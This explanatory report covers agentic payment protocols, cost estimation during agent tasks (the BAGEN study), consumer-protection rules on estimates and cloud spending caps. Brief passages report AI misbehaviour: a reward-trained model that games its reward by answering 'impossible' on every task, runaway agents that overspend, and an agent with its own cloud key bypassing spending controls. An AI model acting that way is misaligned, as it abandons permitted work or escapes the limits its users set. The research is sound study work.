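The Agentic Commerce Protocol leaves weaker evidence of consent than AP2 does. In Checkout.com's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, the platform signs the request with a secret it shares with the payment provider. The signature shows that the request came from the platform, but the user hasn't signed anything. If the user later denies approving the room, the shop has to rely largely on the platform's logs. The shop needs that evidence because the protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec* leaves refunds and chargebacks (payments that a card issuer reverses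 after a complaint) to the shop and its payment provider.

### x402 and payments between machines

x402 is for programs that pay for data or computation one request at a time, often for less than a cent. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a long-standing web error code. Cloudflare's *x402* sets out the steps. The agent requests a page, and the server replies with a price and a payment address. The agent signs a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet and repeats the request. The server has the payment checked and settled, then delivers the page with a confirmation.

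x402's *Payment Schemes* describes a fixed-price scheme and a maximum-price scheme, called `exact` and `upto`, along with one that batches many small payments. The fixed price in its weather data sample is a tenth of a cent.

Under `upto`, the agent signs a maximum, and the server does the work and then charges for actual use. In an example from Base, the buyer authorises $0.10 and pays $0.04. A program on the blockchain rejects any charge above the maximum, but it would not stop a server from always charging the full $0.10. As Ihor points out in *x402 upto vs MPP Sessions*, the buyer has to trust the server to calculate any charge within the maximum correctly.

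Here, too, the message includes the maximum cost but not the likely cost. A sample from Polygon offers a language model's answer for at most $0.05 and lists a limit of 4,096 output tokens, but doesn't include the typical cost. An agent can estimate that from its own receipts. The server may also list several ways to pay, but in x402's own sample the options are the same price on two different blockchains, so choosing between them won't save the user anything.

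x402 has no screen for the user. They may see only that the wallet's balance has fallen, unless the agent's developer builds something better. Each limit also covers only one request. If the ledger agent that made more than 15,000 calls had paid $0.04 for each of them, it would have spent $600 without ever passing its $0.10 limit. Unless the agent's software keeps a running total, the wallet balance is the only overall cap, so users should put in no more than they can afford to lose.

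A rival design called MPP Sessions handles long runs better. According to Ihor, the buyer locks a deposit and then signs a growing total as the work proceeds. The seller can never collect more than the deposit, and a natural time to ask the user for approval is before topping it up. The buyer can't use the deposit for anything else in the meantime, but can reclaim the unspent part after a short wait if the seller stops responding.

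### The card networks' programmes

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, creates a tamper-proof log of the actions a user has authorised. According to The Paypers, it confirms that the user approved the basket if they are present. If they are absent, it gives the merchant enough information to decide whether to ask for another confirmation. Verifiable Intent works with AP2, and Google and Mastercard have contributed it to the FIDO Alliance.

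Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses signed messages, mainly to help merchants tell Visa-approved agents from malicious bots. This makes a shop less likely to block a legitimate agent. But a hotel that recognises the agent still doesn't know whether the user would pay $395, so the programme also includes a process for validating the agent's intent.

Budgets that cover several purchases are harder to enforce, because no single shop sees the total. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. Suppose it spends $70, $90 and $85 at three shops. Another $70 order would bring the total to $315, even though the card is valid and the fourth shop has done nothing wrong.

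EMVCo, the technical body that manages chip card specifications, published a draft framework on 1 September to address this (EMVCo, 2026). It proposes "Intent Services", a shared record of what the user authorised that merchants and card issuers could consult before, during and after a payment. The shared record could also keep the running total across shops that AP2's budget constraint needs. The draft is only a consultation, and nobody has to adopt it. EMVCo doesn't mention forecasts in its announcement, but a record that stores a monthly limit could easily store an expected amount too.

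### The protocols side by side

| Protocol | What the user sees | Limit, and who enforces it | Estimates or cheaper options | Evidence for a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2, user present | Final basket and total | The approved amount; wallet, merchant and processor | No dedicated field | Signed basket, mandates and receipts |
| AP2, user absent | Constraints, such as a $400 maximum | The constraints; wallet and merchant | None, but developers can add a constraint | The same, plus the signed constraints |
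| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The purchase, in the agent's app | Maximum amount for one checkout; the shop's payment provider | No dedicated field | Order, allowance and the platform's logs |
| x402, fixed price | Whatever the developer chooses to show | Exact amount per request; server and blockchain | None | Signed payment and blockchain record |
| x402, maximum price | Whatever the developer chooses to show | Maximum per request; blockchain | A maximum but no typical cost | Signed maximum and actual charge |
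| Card networks | Basket or limits, in the agent's or wallet's app | Merchants and issuers can check limits; shared budgets are a draft | None announced | Log of authorised actions and card records |

AP2 protects an absent user best because the wallet and the merchant each check the purchase against limits the user approved. For a single purchase with the user present, the Agentic Commerce Protocol limits the amount just as tightly, and the two protocols differ mainly in the evidence they provide. x402 suits tiny payments, but its blockchain record shows only which wallet paid whom and how much. If the purchased data turns out to be useless, no card issuer can reverse the transfer.

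None of these protocols would have helped the DN42 user much, since blocking the card charge after the servers had run would only have left an unpaid bill. The protocols also don't account for strangers' time, so an agent could send 200 emails without triggering a check.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature on an AP2 mandate shows that whoever controls the key signed its contents. Concluding that the user saw those contents also requires trusting the confirmation screen, so AP2's specification slightly overstates what verified mandates can prove when it says they can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw".

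In one of AP2's two trust models, the signing key belongs to the agent's provider. This is simpler to set up, but if the user says the approval screen never appeared, the main evidence against them comes from the company they are accusing. In the other model, the user signs with a credential from a separate issuer, such as their bank. This signature is better evidence, particularly for large purchases. AP2 sets no rules on how long anyone must keep the mandates, so an agent's app should let users download their own copies.

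Even a perfect record of the screen would show only what the user approved, not how carefully they considered it. A user who gives a fingerprint after eight seconds produces the same kind of signature as one who first spends ten minutes comparing hotels. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds when they decided on every action.

A limit is particularly easy to misunderstand. Some users who sign for $400 would be happy to pay that much, while others want the agent to find the cheapest suitable room and never go above $400. The mandate is the same in both cases, and agents like those that Shimizu and colleagues tested won't spend more cautiously as the price nears the limit. The Trusted Surface could let users choose which they mean, or at least display a notice that the agent may spend the full amount.

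Who bears the loss in a dispute is a legal question, but signed mandates will affect the answer. A mandate with a $400 limit protects the user from a $900 charge. For the $395 room, it mostly helps the hotel and the agent's provider, who can show that the user agreed to the limit. The user has no equivalent proof that the agent told them to expect $310 to $380.

The provider could correct this imbalance with the technique that ties a mandate to a basket, by hashing the full disclosure, with its range, risks and alternatives, and putting the hash in the mandate before the user signs. The provider couldn't falsely claim after a $395 booking that it had forecast $380 to $420. This wouldn't prove that the user understood the disclosure, but it would show whether they had the information they needed to decide.

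## Asking again when costs run over

A signed limit blocks the payment that would exceed it, but by then the user may have spent nearly the whole sum on a job that was never going to work. An agent can prevent some of that waste by updating its estimate as it works and asking the user again as soon as the estimate falls outside the approved range.

### How BAGEN tests estimates made during a task

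*BAGEN* measures how well agents make such updates. The researchers first let an agent finish a task with no budget limit and recorded the cost of every step. They then replayed the record to the same model, pausing after each step except the last. At each pause, the model saw the work so far and its cost, and had to estimate a range for the remaining cost or answer "impossible". The researchers knew how the run had ended, so they could check every answer. They didn't ask for estimates during the live run because making them uses tokens.

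They tested five models on four kinds of task. Three used the internal budget: Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets), questions that need several searches, and the bug fixes in SWE-bench. In the fourth, the agent committed money, time and storage space while running a simulated warehouse business based on the sales of a real US electronics distributor.

If a run succeeded and the range contained the true remaining cost *R*, the range scored

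1 − (upper figure − lower figure)/*R*,

with a minimum of zero. Suppose a run still needs 10,000 tokens. A range of 9,000 to 12,000 scores 0.7. A range of 4,000 to 9,000 scores zero because it misses, and so does 2,000 to 14,000 because it is wider than the true figure. Answering "impossible" on a run that succeeded also scores zero.

This score penalizes wide ranges too heavily to be a good guide for disclosures. The range of $2.40 to $12.40 built earlier from 20 past jobs would score zero on every job under $10. The hit rate, the share of ranges that contain the true cost, is more useful to a user. It still needs careful interpretation, because the prompts called for the tightest range that would still contain the true cost and never specified a target such as 80%.

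### Low estimates and late alarms

On SWE-bench, the range contained the true remaining cost 6.5% to 44.3% of the time. The last column of the table shows the share of tokens spent on failed runs that the user would have saved by stopping when the model first output "impossible".

| Model | Tasks solved | Hit rate | Tokens saved on failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 30.3% | 29.1% |
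| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 22.3% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 44.3% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.3% | 6.5% | 7.0% |

The model that was best at fixing bugs was not the best at estimating. Across all tasks, success and estimate quality were only weakly correlated (about 0.35), so a developer can't assume that a more capable agent gives better warnings.

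When the ranges missed, they were usually too low, for all 20 combinations of model and task and at every stage of the run. The models used little or no reasoning, and newer models have come out since, so current agents may do better.

The models were also slow to detect failure. On runs that ended in failure, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

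Developers can improve warnings with simple arithmetic. In the warehouse task, the researchers compared the models with a formula that assumes each remaining step will use as much money or storage space as the average step so far. The models were mostly better at forecasting storage space, but the formula was often about as good at forecasting money.

An agent can also use past records to update the chance of an overrun during a job, without calling a model. With the 20 jobs used earlier, a new job starts with just under a 10% chance of costing more than $12.40. Once it has passed $6.70, the fifteenth-lowest cost, only six of the 21 possible places for its final cost among the past costs remain. Two of those are above $12.40, so the chance has risen to one in three.

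### Stopping at the first alarm

Across all four tasks, stopping at the first "impossible" saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The rule can save this much even though the models recognise failure late, because a single "impossible" ends the run. A long run gives the model many chances to produce one, even if it rates the task feasible at most of them.

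The highest figure, 64% for GPT-5.2, comes in large part from the warehouse task, where the researchers deliberately made half the goals unreachable. GPT-5.2 saved 91% there but also raised a false alarm at 14% of the checkpoints in runs that could have succeeded. The SWE-bench results are probably a better guide to ordinary jobs. No model raised a false alarm on them, though each had only 18 to 40 failed runs, and the researchers checked only a sample of the steps.

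Whether to stop automatically depends on what the result is worth. Of 100 jobs like those in the earlier example, 30 fail, at an average cost of $9.50 each, or $285 in total. Suppose early stopping saves half of that, about $142, but also ends three jobs that would have succeeded. Stopping early then makes sense if each result is worth $20, but not if each is worth $100. For valuable jobs, the agent should therefore pause when the alarm goes off and ask the user whether to continue, so that a false alarm interrupts the user without losing the result.

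### What training changed

The researchers also trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these estimates on Sokoban, using examples with the right answers. Its judgments of whether a run could still succeed were correct in 25.5% of cases before training and about 90% after.

Ranges improved much less. Coverage rose from 10.5% to 47% after further training with rewards for narrow, correct ranges. The 47% that *BAGEN* presents as the ceiling applies only to this model and this puzzle. With the same method, coverage reached 56.7% on the search questions and 78.5% on warehouse costs. On Sokoban, a version trained to give ranges of 1,000 tokens either side of its guess reached more than 90%, but ranges that wide are of little use in a puzzle with a limit of 2,500 tokens.

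Two other results should make developers cautious. Models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their score on another. When the researchers trained a model with rewards without first showing it examples, it learned to answer "impossible" every time, which earned a small, safe reward. An agent trained that way would avoid overspending by giving up on every task.

### Laws on estimates that prove wrong

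Legislators have dealt with unreliable estimates for decades. Their rules differ in what triggers them and in who pays.

| Rule | Trigger | What happens | Who pays the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mortgage closing costs | Any increase in some fees, more than 10% in total for others | The lender refunds the excess, unless it had a valid reason to revise the estimate | Lender |
| US medical bills for patients not using insurance | A bill at least $400 above the estimate | An independent reviewer sets the price if the patient asks | Provider, unless the extra care was necessary and unforeseeable |
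| US household movers | More than 110% of a non-binding estimate | The mover must hand over the goods for 110% | Customer, but later |
| California car repairs | Any amount above the estimate | The shop needs new consent before the extra work | Shop, if it didn't get consent |
| EU mobile data roaming | About €50 a month by default | Data stops unless the customer chooses to continue | Customer, if they continue |
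| US recurring debits | A changed amount, or one outside an agreed range | The customer gets written notice ten days ahead | Customer, unless they stop the payment |

The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Certain mortgage and variable-rate transactions* (2022) requires mortgage lenders to send a Loan Estimate within three business days of an application. The lender's own fees generally can't rise after that. Recording fees, and outside services that the borrower could shop around for, can rise by up to 10% in total. If the lender estimated $1,000 for these and they cost $1,150, it must refund $50. Some other costs, such as property insurance, can rise by any amount if the lender based its estimate on the best information it reasonably had.

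The lender can issue a revised estimate if the borrower changes the request, if information the lender relied on turns out to be wrong, or if something unexpected happens. It then has three business days to send the new figures. These rules once left a gap known in the industry as a "black hole". CFPB's *Federal Mortgage Disclosure Requirements Under the Truth in Lending Act (Regulation Z)* (2018) explains that a lender that learned of a higher cost after sending the final disclosure sometimes couldn't use a revised estimate, even for a legitimate increase. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, changed the rule to close the gap. An agent's developer should check for a similar gap between the final confirmation and the payment.

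Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for the patient-provider dispute resolution process*, patients have 120 days from the first medical bill to start a dispute. The provider must show that the extra cost was medically necessary and that the provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. Otherwise the price drops to the estimate, and the patient pays nothing for anything missing from the estimate. According to *Dispute a medical bill*, a guide from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a dispute costs $25 and can't increase the bill.

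The 110% rule limits what a mover can demand on delivery. According to *Delivery of My Shipment (Subpart G)*, guidance from the US trucking regulator FMCSA, the mover can add the cost of services the customer requested later and some charges for unusually difficult deliveries. It can still bill for the rest of the overrun afterwards, so the rule mainly stops movers from withholding furniture until the customer pays in full.

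Under the California Business and Professions Code, a car repair shop can't charge anything above its estimate unless the customer consents after the shop finds that the estimate is too low and before it does the extra work. A general "do whatever it needs" at the start therefore doesn't count. The customer can name someone else in writing to approve extra work, but not the shop itself. The state's Bureau of Automotive Repair also requires the new estimate to include the revised total, not just the price of the addition.

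EU phone customers using data roaming get a warning at 80% of their limit and another when they reach it. If they don't reply, the operator must stop the data and the charges. Outside the EU, the cut-off doesn't apply where the foreign network can't report usage in real time, and the operator must warn customers that they don't have this protection. Cloud customers whose billing data is a day old would benefit from a similar warning that spending may not be cut off at their limit.

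*Preauthorized transfers*, a section of Regulation E in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets customers stop a recurring debit up to three business days before it is due. With ten days' notice, they have about a week to decide whether to stop it. The rule doesn't cap the amount, so a customer who misses the notice is still charged.

### Choosing a rule for an agent

A fixed margin for overruns is too loose for small costs and too strict for large ones, while a percentage margin has the opposite problem. With a $400 margin, a $300 medical bill could more than double without a review, but a $40,000 bill would need one if it rose by more than 1%. With a 10% margin, an agent would interrupt the user over an extra $0.50 on a $5 job, which isn't worth it, but could overspend by $4,000 on a $40,000 job without asking.

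The threshold rule suggests giving an agent a small fixed margin. If an interruption costs the user $0.17 and one user in ten would object to an overrun, asking is worthwhile once the expected overrun exceeds $1.70. The agent could therefore be allowed to go $2 over the range to finish a job. The $2 must cover the whole task, as the mortgage rule's 10% covers a group of fees, or the agent could spend an extra $2 at every step.

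When an agent spends money quickly, stopping is a better default than notifying the user. Ten days' notice works for an electricity bill but not for an agent that makes hundreds of paid calls a minute.

Who should pay depends on why the cost rose. If the user adds 2,000 photos to a sorting job, a new estimate is fair, as it is when a borrower asks for a different loan. If the agent got stuck in a loop, its provider was better placed than the user to prevent the loss and should absorb it. The medical rule puts the burden of proof on the provider. That makes sense for agents too, because the agent's provider has the logs.

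One objection is that providers would pad their estimates. The mortgage, medical, moving and repair rules apply only when the cost is too high compared with the estimate, so they give sellers a reason to estimate high. Checking past ranges for padding would limit this. The medical threshold also tempts providers to exceed their estimates, since they can bill $399 over without risking a review.

California bars repair shops from approving their own extra work, and a similar rule should apply to agents. A second model from the same company shouldn't approve an overrun on the user's behalf, because the company has an interest in selling tokens.

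### Whether to spend more

Suppose a job is worth $55 to a user, who approves $50 for it. The agent has spent $48 and expects to need about $45 more for a 60% chance of success. The expected value of continuing is 0.6 × $55, or $33, which is $12 less than the expected cost, so the user should stop. The $48 is a sunk cost. It is gone whatever the user decides, so it shouldn't affect the decision.

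In general, continuing is worthwhile when *p* × *V* > *R*, where *p* is the chance of success from this point, *V* is the value of the result and *R* is the remaining cost. The table applies this rule to the same $55 job.

| Already spent | Still needed | Chance of success | Expected gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $48 | $45 | 60% | $33.00 | Stop |
| $5 | $45 | 60% | $33.00 | Stop |
| $48 | $5 | 90% | $49.50 | Continue |
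| $70 | $5 | 90% | $49.50 | Continue |

In the last row, the user has already lost money on the job, but paying $5 more for a 90% chance of $55 is still a good deal. Refusing because the job is over budget would be as much of a mistake as continuing because of the money already spent.

People find it hard to ignore money already spent. In a 1985 study by Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer, participants decided whether to spend money on a plane that was worse than a competitor's. Of those told that the company had already spent 90% of the project's budget, 85% chose to spend the money, compared with 17% of those told nothing about earlier spending. A message that opens with "You've already spent $48" could therefore push users to carry on.

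The agent usually doesn't know what the result is worth to the user, but it can divide the remaining cost by the chance of success. Here $45/0.6 is $75, so continuing makes sense only if the result is worth more than $75. A second disclosure could look like this (the figures for similar jobs are invented):

> **Spend about $45 more? Only worth it if the result is worth over $75 to you.**
>
> The scans are harder to read than I expected. Similar jobs needed $30 to $60 more from here, and about 6 in 10 succeeded. The $48 spent so far is gone either way. I've saved the work, and nothing runs until you answer.
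>
> *Stop here · Continue, up to $60 more*

Sometimes a smaller step is better than either stopping or committing the whole remaining $45. If the user could learn for certain whether the job can succeed by spending the first $5, they could spend the other $40 only in the 60% of cases where it can. The average gain is 0.6 × ($55 − $40) − $5, or $4, compared with an average loss of $12 from committing the whole $45.

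The agent should also correct its own forecast before applying the rule. If remaining costs have been 1.5 times what it forecast in the past, it should treat "$25 more" as $37.50, which is a reason to stop the $55 job even though $25 was a reason to continue.

The earlier the agent asks, the more money the user can save. If the agent had forecast the $93 total when it had spent $24, the user could have stopped there and lost half as much. The agent should therefore ask as soon as its forecast exceeds the approved range, even if its spending is still within that range. Because models detect overruns late, ordinary software should also force a new estimate at fixed points, such as when a quarter and then half of the approved sum has been spent.

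### Alerts that come too late

A budget alert can't go out until the spending data behind it updates. Kelly, in a post for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, quotes Amazon's documentation for its budget tool. AWS updates the tool's figures up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that a charge can come well before the alert.

If an agent can spend at most *r* dollars an hour and the spending figures can be *T* hours old, the alert has to go off *r* × *T* dollars below the limit. With a $400 limit, $20 an hour and a 12-hour delay, the alert has to go off at $160. At $40 an hour, the agent can spend $480 between updates, so no alert level is low enough. The DN42 servers and their duplicates cost about $270 an hour on average, or more than $3,200 in 12 hours.

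AWS also offers controls that act sooner. A quota can block a sixth server as soon as the agent requests it, regardless of the billing data. A budget can also trigger a block on new resources, but it depends on the same delayed billing data, and blocking new servers doesn't by itself stop the charges for those already running.

Google now offers a faster cap for some services. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, announced a preview that lets customers set a monthly limit on one service within one project. The customer gets emails at 50%, 80% and 100% of the limit. For AI services, Google blocks further paid use within minutes after the customer reaches the limit. Google deletes nothing, and the block stays until someone lifts it. Google still bills for fixed commitments.

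This would have helped with many runaway jobs, but it has gaps. The preview covers the Gemini API, Google's platform for agents and two services for running code, but doesn't list ordinary rented servers like those in the DN42 case. Even a short delay can be expensive. The ledger agent spent more than $800 a minute, so a three-minute delay would have cost about $2,500. A monthly limit also doesn't cap individual tasks, so a job approved for $50 could spend $2,000 under a $2,000 monthly cap.

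Prepaid credit is another kind of cap, and several model providers sell it. It limits spending only if the customer turns off automatic top-ups, and even then the provider may take a while to cut off access. OpenAI has warned customers that this delay can leave them with a negative balance.

Kelly argues that a limit should apply to each run, because a limit on a whole account may stop every other job that uses it. Waxell sells tools for this, but the argument is sound. The software that passes on the agent's requests can keep a running total of spending and refuse any call whose maximum price would take the total over the limit. For rented servers, it should also count the cost of running them until the next check. Kelly acknowledges that an agent with its own cloud key can bypass this software, so the developer also has to take the key away.

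### The harm of stopping halfway

A hard cap can leave the user worse off than if the agent had never started. Suppose the $55 job is to move a shop's orders to a new database, and undoing a half-finished move costs $40. Let *S* be the value of what the user has if the work stops now, or fails later, which here is −$40. Continuing is worthwhile when

*p* × (*V* − *S*) > *R*.

With a 60% chance of success, the expected gain from continuing rather than stopping is 0.6 × $95, or $57. That is more than the remaining cost of $45, so the agent should continue, although it should stop if quitting is free. If stopping left the user with a partial result worth $20, the expected gain would be $21, and the case for stopping would be stronger than when quitting is free.

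Before the work starts, the user needs to know what it would cost to stop partway and go back. California requires a similar disclosure from car repairers that have to take a vehicle apart to find a fault. Under the Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Tear Down Disclosure Requirements for Automotive Repair Dealers* (2025), the first estimate must include the cost of reassembly and of parts that disassembly normally destroys. The shop must also state the longest time reassembly could take and warn the customer if it might be unable to restore the car. An agent could write, "If you stop me partway, going back to the old database costs about $40 and takes two hours."

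The agent should then hold back enough money to undo its work. If the cap is $50 and undoing the work would cost $40, the agent would have to stop or ask again after spending $10. It shouldn't start a job like that under a $50 cap unless it can divide the job into steps that each leave the shop with a working database.

Waiting for an answer can be expensive too. If four servers at $5.90 an hour each keep running while the user sleeps for eight hours, they cost $188.80 in total. Before it asks, the agent should save its progress and shut down whatever it can restart cheaply. Some services have to keep running, such as a website that takes customers' orders, and a spending cap that someone must lift by hand could keep such a service offline all night. For these services, the user should agree in advance on a small reserve and a person to call.

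Stopping also affects people outside the agreement. If the agent has asked hotels to hold rooms for a trip that the user then drops, it should release the rooms before it shuts down, because the hotels may be turning away other guests.
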